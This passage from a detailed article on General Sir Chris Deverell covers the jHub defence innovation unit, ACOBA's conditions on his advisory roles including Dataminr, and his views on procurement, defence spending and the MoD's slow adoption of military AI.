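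The counts are harder to assess because they are Deverell's own and he did not say how many people used each product. A device used by one medical team would count the same as software used across a whole command. Some of the projects were classified, and the examples he could discuss were mostly medical: a blood fridge that troops can carry on patrol, a portable X-ray machine, and a device that reads a patient's vital signs and sends them to a hospital in Britain for quicker diagnosis. He said that such equipment was making survival more likely. Having blood close to the point of injury could plausibly do that, but he gave no casualty figures.

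He gave part of the credit to the jHub's commercial officer, a civil servant who made sure that the unit wrote its contracts properly. He said the jHub would not have had the same results without her.

### Twenty projects and nineteen failures

Deverell wanted people to judge the jHub on all its projects together. Under the charter, the command would accept little risk that the whole effort would produce nothing useful, so it accepted a high risk of failure in any one project and planned to start more projects than it expected to finish.

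Deverell illustrated the idea to the Lords committee with a set of 20 projects, which would be a success overall if 19 failed and one succeeded on a large scale. To take invented figures, 20 trials at £100,000 each cost £2 million, and a single product that saves £5 million pays for all of them. A manager who tries to avoid any failure will choose only safe projects and may never find that product. Venture capital funds work this way, though Deverell added that their ratio is perhaps not as steep as 19 to one.

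The jHub delivered 39 projects in two years. If only one project in 20 had succeeded, it would have had to start nearly 800, so its failure rate must have been far below 95%. Deverell did not give the actual rate. Outsiders cannot judge whether the portfolio was worth the money without knowing how many projects failed, what they cost and what the successes were worth.

Deverell recalled putting the argument to a Defence Secretary and expecting no objection. The minister "looked horrified" and asked whether he really accepted from the outset that 19 projects might fail. Deverell said yes, and told the committee it could imagine how the conversation went from there. He did not name the minister, who could have been Michael Fallon, in office when the jHub opened, or Gavin Williamson, who visited it with Deverell for a briefing (Ministry of Defence, 2019).

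The minister's reaction was understandable, because Parliament and the press examine failures one at a time, and a Defence Secretary who has to explain a wasted contract gets little help from the success of another. Deverell accepted later in the session that politicians "take a kicking" for procurement failures. Lord Campbell of Pittenweem, a committee member, objected that a country with a small defence budget can afford fewer gambles than the United States. Deverell replied that taking more risk does not always cost more and might save money in some areas. He said he was talking essentially about software and would not buy tanks, fighter jets or submarines in this way.

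With that limit, the argument is strong. It depends on each failure being cheap and somebody stopping the weak projects early. The jHub's short pilots were designed for this, but the wider department was bad at it. The advisory panel found that the MoD stopped very few projects once it had committed to them, and that fear of failure kept people from taking chances. It recommended that the MoD "permit failure" and look at portfolios rather than individual projects, which is close to what Deverell had been saying.

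### The jHub after Deverell

Each panel member had spent time with one of the innovation hubs. The panel thought the hubs were having a positive effect, but that they duplicated one another's work, chose their priorities poorly and sometimes competed needlessly. The report does not name the jHub, so these findings may not apply to it. Stringer described the same problem four years later. He said the commands sometimes worked on exactly the same project four times over, and that in 2020 his staff had to work hard just to find out where the money for experiments was going.

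Deverell's last day in command was 9 May 2019. His successor, General Sir Patrick Sanders, kept the jHub and chaired its committee, and Middleton expected the team to grow. During the pandemic the jHub helped the health service's digital unit collect data on COVID-19 symptoms, according to Defence Online. By January 2025 its projects included replicas of enemy attack drones for troops to practise against, a system that simulates battle effects without live or blank rounds, and a nine-day immersive language course. Later that year its medical branch had an app that translates speech between medics and patients offline, according to Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *100 days of cyber specialist operations command* (2025).

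The emphasis has shifted slightly since Deverell's time. Most projects now start with a problem a user has already identified, and searching for unexpected technology has become the smaller part of the work.

In July 2025 the government launched UK Defence Innovation to bring together the MoD's innovation bodies. The announcement, *A new era for defence innovation* (2025), names three organisations that would merge into it, but not the jHub. RUSI's *Same, Same but Different?* described the new body as an umbrella that would also cover the commands' own units, on terms that were still unclear. Five months on, Resilience Media's *Five Months After Launch, UK Defence Innovation is Still Missing in Action* reported finding no website for it and no calls for proposals. A minister's written answer to Parliament in November 2025, *Defence* (Carns, 2025), said the jHub was delivering projects to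 users and working closely with the new organisation. This was more than six years after Deverell, who set up the jHub, had left Joint Forces Command.

### From Joint Forces Command to Strategic Command

In his last weeks in post, Deverell predicted that people would increasingly see JFC as "defence's strategic command". The government announced that name in July 2019, and it took effect in December. In September 2025 the organisation became Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, which had 26,000 people at 130 sites that December. Vickers (2026), in *Is Britain's Military Winning The War In Cyberspace?*, treats it as the military's cyber command, though cyber is only part of its work.

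Stringer told the Lords committee that when he arrived in 2018, the MoD lacked a "theory of winning", by which he meant a constantly updated account of how British forces would beat a particular opponent. JFC already had the people who could produce one, in its doctrine centre, its joint warfare staff and the Defence Academy. He set out to combine them into an "intellectual engine", and then to build a "gearbox" to connect their ideas to the services' spending. This partly worked, but he thought "something got lost" when JFC was first renamed, as Strategic Command.

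He did not say exactly what, but the rest of his evidence suggests that he meant the gearbox. His staff continued to write well-regarded papers about future warfare, but Head Office made little use of them when the government began its Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy. In 2018 he had helped to win agreement for a board that could adjust the force between major defence reviews, but it never went ahead as planned. Stringer was defending his own organisation, so he was not neutral, and he placed most of the blame well above the command. The Levene reforms had given the money to the four commands early on, in the hope that the forces they built would fit together. The review that created JFC had therefore left its commander to promote joint warfare without control of the budgets that paid for most of it.

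As a remedy, Stringer proposed a proper military strategic headquarters under the Chief of the Defence Staff that could move resources between the services. By July 2025 the MoD had a body with that name, and a statement to the UK Parliament described the renamed command as part of it.

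## Advisory work and public views on defence technology since 2019

Deverell left his post at Joint Forces Command on 9 May 2019 and left Crown service on 12 September. He told ACOBA that in the four months between, he had dealt with the MoD only on administrative matters. Most of ACOBA's restrictions on his later work ran from the September date.

He set up a consultancy, Deverell Innovation Ventures, that year. In *About me*, he describes a portfolio of advisory roles for start-ups and venture capital investors, mostly in defence, and adds "supplier" to the positions he has held in procurement. The consultancy tells clients that an innovation exists only when users have something new in their hands, which was also the jHub's test. For a business, it adds that revenue and profit must grow.

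Deverell joined the Council of Oxford University, its governing body, as an external member in February 2020, according to ACOBA's *Deverell, Chris*. He also sat on the Commission for Smart Government, a group of business leaders and former senior officials who wanted to overhaul the machinery of government in response to the pandemic. Deverell Innovation Ventures' *Boots as well as Bots* describes the Percy Hobart Fellowship, which he created with Daniel Korski, head of the company PUBLIC, to encourage service personnel to take up new technology. The fellowship began as a pilot with the Royal Navy. At Oxford he became a mentor in the Creative Destruction Lab, an international programme that helps young technology companies grow.

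### ACOBA's conditions

ACOBA considered the consultancy together with an early client, NightDragon Security, a San Francisco firm that invests in cybersecurity companies and advises them. In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2020), a letter of that February, the committee set five conditions, which the Defence Secretary accepted:

- Deverell could not use privileged information from his time in service. This condition had no end date.
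- For two years he could not lobby the UK government for his clients, or use his contacts there to influence policy or win them business or funding.
- For two years he could not lobby people he had come to know in other governments and organisations, including the jHub, to win business for the consultancy.
- For two years he could not advise any company on a bid or contract relating directly to the MoD's work.
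- For two years he had to consult ACOBA before he accepted a new commission or changed an existing one.

The two-year conditions ended in September 2021. NightDragon raised few difficulties because the MoD had no relationship with the firm and the jHub had not bought cybersecurity products while Deverell was in post. He thought he might later become a director of one of the companies NightDragon invested in, but ACOBA said it could not judge the risk of such a role without knowing the company, so he would have to apply again.

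### Dataminr

Dataminr was a harder case, because Deverell had helped to approve its contract. The company sells software that alerts customers to the first signs of an attack, accident or other major event. After a jHub pilot, the five-member Innovation Committee approved a contract to supply alerts to special forces, Defence Intelligence and others. The MoD told ACOBA that the contracts were worth £2 million for the year from June 2018 and £2.5 million for the year from June 2019. The second year began after Deverell had left his post.

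In spring 2020 ACOBA considered Deverell's request to become a paid, part-time adviser to Dataminr. The agreement would last 12 months and could be renewed. He said he would advise on global strategy and business development and have no contact with the MoD.

ACOBA considered whether the job might look like a reward for a decision Deverell had made in office, and judged the risk that he had made it in the hope of getting the job to be low. He had not dealt directly with Dataminr while at JFC, and the company had to complete a successful pilot before its contract could reach him. The other four members of the Innovation Committee had equal votes. Nearly two years had passed since the decision, and both Deverell and the MoD said that no other company could have met the requirement at the time. ACOBA would normally have imposed a waiting period for a job so close to his old one, but decided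 that enough time had passed.

It did add two conditions, each lasting two years from his last day in Crown service. He could not advise Dataminr on any UK defence requirement. He also could take no part in its existing contracts with the MoD or the wider government, or in any bid to renew or expand them.

The pilot and the lapse of time are good reasons. The equal votes are a weaker reason, because the other four members worked in the command that Deverell led. The assurance that Dataminr had no rival was not independent, since it came from the department that bought the product and from a man who had voted to buy it. Nothing in the official papers suggests that Deverell acted improperly.

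Critics of the wider system, including MPs, complained for years that ACOBA could only advise. It had no legal power to enforce its conditions and relied heavily on information from applicants and their former departments. The government moved ACOBA's functions to other bodies in 2025.

### Other companies

Deverell's undated biography at the Creative Destruction Lab lists seven more companies he advises. The start dates below come from Zonebourse, a French investor-data site, and are approximate because some of its other dates for him do not match ACOBA's letters.

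| Company | Business | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes & Links | Software for managing project risk | April 2020 |
| Helsing | AI software for defence | September 2021 |
| Interos | Software for tracking supply chain risk | January 2022 |
| NewOrbit | Low-orbit satellites | March 2023 |
| CACI UK | British arm of an American technology contractor | Unknown |
| Conceal | Web browser security | Unknown |
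| Babcock | Support for warships and other military equipment | Unknown |

No dated record shows that he still holds any of these seven roles. In October 2022 he told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that he was a mentor at the lab and a venture partner in a San Francisco cybersecurity investment business. The Oxford Internet Institute's March 2025 podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* introduced him as an adviser to many defence start-ups but did not name them.

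His advisory work is relevant to his public views because much of what he recommends would help companies like his clients. But he was open about this work with the Lords committee, and he was already urging the armed forces to buy from commercial technology firms in 2017, before he had any clients.

### The 2020 Telegraph article

Deverell argued in the Daily Telegraph on 7 September 2020 that British defence always needed either more money or less ambition, and that since the Second World War it had usually ended up with less capability. According to the summary by Deverell Innovation Ventures, he thought the only way out of this problem was to do better at lower cost. Because the MoD had repeatedly failed to do the same things more cheaply, he argued that it would have to do things differently, by embracing digital innovation. He proposed spending 10% of budgets on this and creating the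 post of Chief Digital Officer.

Britain was then spending roughly £40 billion a year on defence. If he meant a tenth of the whole budget, that was about £4 billion a year, and the argument was based on no new money being available. The services would have had to give up existing plans to find the money, which would have reduced their ordinary military capability in the short term.

### Spending after Ukraine

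By October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Deverell was also calling for higher defence spending. He told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that he had doubted whether the £24 billion increase accompanying the Integrated Review was enough, and was now certain it was not. He did not know whether the right level was 3% of GDP, which Liz Truss, then prime minister, had promised by the end of the decade.

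Lord Stirrup, a former head of the armed forces, asked Deverell for his priorities. Deverell first listed areas the MoD had neglected because it thought war with an equal opponent unlikely, including ground-based air defence, electronic warfare, long-range precision weapons, ammunition stocks and industrial capacity. He said the war in Ukraine had also shown the importance of drones, and he had "real concerns" about how British forces would cope with cheap swarms of them. He expected the answer to combine networked guns and sensors with some AI. He also listed areas the MoD was already funding, but probably not enough, including cyber, the protection of undersea cables and the Army's ability to fight a major war.

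He called this "a big shopping list", with about 15 items in no order of importance. Later in the session he criticised the MoD for running too many programmes at once instead of finishing one and moving to the next, but his own list would not have helped a minister to choose. He was clearer about the size of the Army. He refused to start from a number of soldiers and said he would first decide what tasks the force had to do.

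Deverell said the MoD had bought ammunition in large batches, without the steady contracts that keep a production line going, and that Britain would have been "in deep trouble" if it had used ammunition at Ukraine's rate. He wanted the MoD to hold bigger stocks and to pay manufacturers to maintain the ability to raise production quickly. He accepted that this money could not also be spent on more equipment or a larger force.

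At a conference in Tel Aviv two years later, Deverell took some of the blame for how armed forces had bought equipment. CTech's *Sir Chris Deverell at DefenseTech Summit 2024* (2024) reported him as saying that armed forces used to "seek the exquisite", meaning small numbers of very expensive platforms, and that "we just ignored" the need for mass production. He had run land equipment at DE&S for nearly four years of that period.

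### Why good trials come to nothing

Deverell told the Lords committee that the valley of death had several causes. One was that people confuse invention with innovation. He said scientists want the credit for inventing something, when combining existing technologies, as Apple did with the iPhone, is usually more effective. He also said that many people in defence research regard a proof of concept as the finished job.

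He also thought the MoD paid too much attention to requirements, and claimed that no major weapons system of the twentieth century had come from one. That is too sweeping, since Boeing designed the B-29, which dropped the atomic bombs, to a US Army Air Corps specification. His examples of radar, the tank and the atomic bomb support the more modest claim that a requirement is a poor way to find something its writer has never imagined.

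Delay was another cause. "We should trade in time, not money," he said, because the MoD does not count what it loses by waiting. He recalled that Sweden or Denmark, he could not remember which, had gone through three cycles of new armoured vehicles in five years.

Deverell's most contentious proposal was to replace competitions for innovative products with an open call, after which the MoD would try the most promising offer and buy it if it worked. He did not want to abolish competition for other purchases. The MoD runs competitions partly because they leave an audit trail, which lets officials show that one bid cost less than another. Deverell said this does not necessarily produce value for money and can ruin a start-up, if the MoD tries the company's idea and then holds a competition in which an established contractor takes the idea and wins.

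Dataminr's contract resembles this model and shows its drawback. A buyer who goes straight from trial to purchase can move fast and reward the firm that made the effort, but outsiders have to trust the buyer's judgement that no other firm could have done the job as well or as cheaply. Deverell's proposal would need some other check, such as publishing the trial results or limiting the size of the first order.

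He also wanted the MoD to change what he called its "Elizabethan HR processes". Senior staff change jobs so often that anyone can blame a predecessor. His own quick moves between equipment posts are an example of this turnover. He recommended longer postings, beginning with the service chiefs, and promotion or higher pay for those who stay in a job.

### Money for the successes

To address the lack of money after a successful trial, Deverell proposed reserving funds, either centrally or in each command, for whatever had done well in demonstrations.

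Lord Campbell's objection about small defence budgets applies most strongly here. Deverell replied that some risks cost nothing extra, that the British equipment programme was still a large sum, and that the Americans wasted a lot of theirs. This is a good answer for software trials, which are cheap, but it works less well for the reserve. A commander short of ammunition has to leave money unspent for a product that may not exist yet, and will be strongly tempted to use it for something else. A small reserve might survive that pressure, but it could fund only a few successes.

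In Tel Aviv he went further and said there was "no fundamental reason" why the venture capital and start-up model could not work in defence as it had elsewhere. In his experience, start-ups could attract much better technical talent than the MoD because investors' money let them pay for it. There is at least one serious reason to doubt that the model will transfer, which is that a defence start-up may depend on one government that investors cannot make buy, while a consumer software company can find millions of customers. In June 2026 City AM's *UK defence chief* reported a survey by the trade association techUK in which 73% of defence technology firms had seen contracts suspended or cancelled in the previous six months. Nearly nine in ten had faced funding delays or cuts. techUK represents the firms and wants the government to spend more, but figures that high suggest a real problem. Some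 money was reaching start-ups, as the MoD had given 13 of them defence contracts worth up to £4 million each the month before.

### Military AI

Deverell's fullest comments on AI in the October 2022 session came in reply to Lord Alton of Liverpool. Alton cited an open letter in which Stephen Hawking and 8,000 others warned of the danger of AI in the hands of authoritarian states, rogue states and terrorists. He then asked Deverell to assess the MoD's new AI strategy and say whether it was realistic. Deverell answered the question but did not discuss the warning.

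He said he did not "fundamentally dissent" from the strategy but was "not convinced that it is going to happen". He thought the MoD already had plenty of strategies and organisations, and gave the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Defence AI Centre as examples of the organisations. Under the MoD's strategy, the unit sets policy and the centre leads on research and technical questions. He called the department "a slow adopter of AI" and said the technology had "hardly penetrated the MoD at all". He said its traditional suppliers had little AI expertise and struggled to recruit data scientists, who could get equity at a start-up. He thought both the MoD and the defence industry were slow, risk-averse and tied up in process.

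Alton then asked whether the MoD was putting too much emphasis on AI at the expense of conventional forces. Deverell did not accept that the two were alternatives, because "AI will be in everything". He said that a drone swarm uses cheap drones and munitions, and that AI makes it work. He said only that "we have to govern it correctly and so on" about control of the technology, then returned to its importance and the MoD's poor record of adopting it.

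That remark is too brief to show what he thought about governance, which he later discussed elsewhere. On 22 June 2023 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) alongside Tsvetelina Van Benthem, a researcher in international law. The committee reported that December. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee wanted the government to adopt working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons, and it rejected the argument that any definition would soon be out of date. Deverell did not necessarily share these conclusions.

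In the 2025 podcast he spoke with Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they attributed slow adoption to complex procurement, uncertain regulation and systems that do not work together. They also called for a public debate about how much risk and which ethical trade-offs people would accept from military AI. This is much more than he had said on the subject in 2022, although the summary does not separate his views from hers.

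Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, has since confirmed much of Deverell's criticism. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), he described several working projects, including one in which soldiers in Estonia use AI to make decisions faster, but said that such uses "remain small scale and to some extent experimental". At another conference that April, an audience member had said it was the fourth year running he had heard speakers there talk about the need to act quickly.

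Knighton announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force that reports directly to him. It can hire people outside the standard recruitment process and sign contracts without several layers of approval. Its four tasks are combining intelligence from many sources, mapping electronic signals on the battlefield, automating operational planning, and fielding drone swarms. The planning work will start at Permanent Joint Headquarters, which was part of Deverell's old command.

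The task force has much in common with the jHub, especially its small set of projects and its direct route to a senior commander. Knighton said that the technology for most of these tasks already existed and that the MoD was still not using it. Deverell had made a similar point to the Lords in 2022. Knighton was more explicit than Deverell about control, saying that humans would remain accountable for decisions, above all those about lethal force, and that a new advisory group would include experts in ethics.

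Noah Sylvia, a researcher at RUSI, put more weight on old computers than Deverell or Knighton did. In RUSI's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of 'killer robots'* (2026), he said that some of the armed forces' essential programs were decades old and did not connect to one another, so the MoD was struggling to modernise them before it could "add the AI on top". Knighton mentioned the difficulty of working with legacy systems only in passing. Deverell, whose command had included information systems until 2019, listed the MoD's unfinished "digital backbone" among his spending priorities in 2022, but he did not give it as a reason for the slow adoption of AI.
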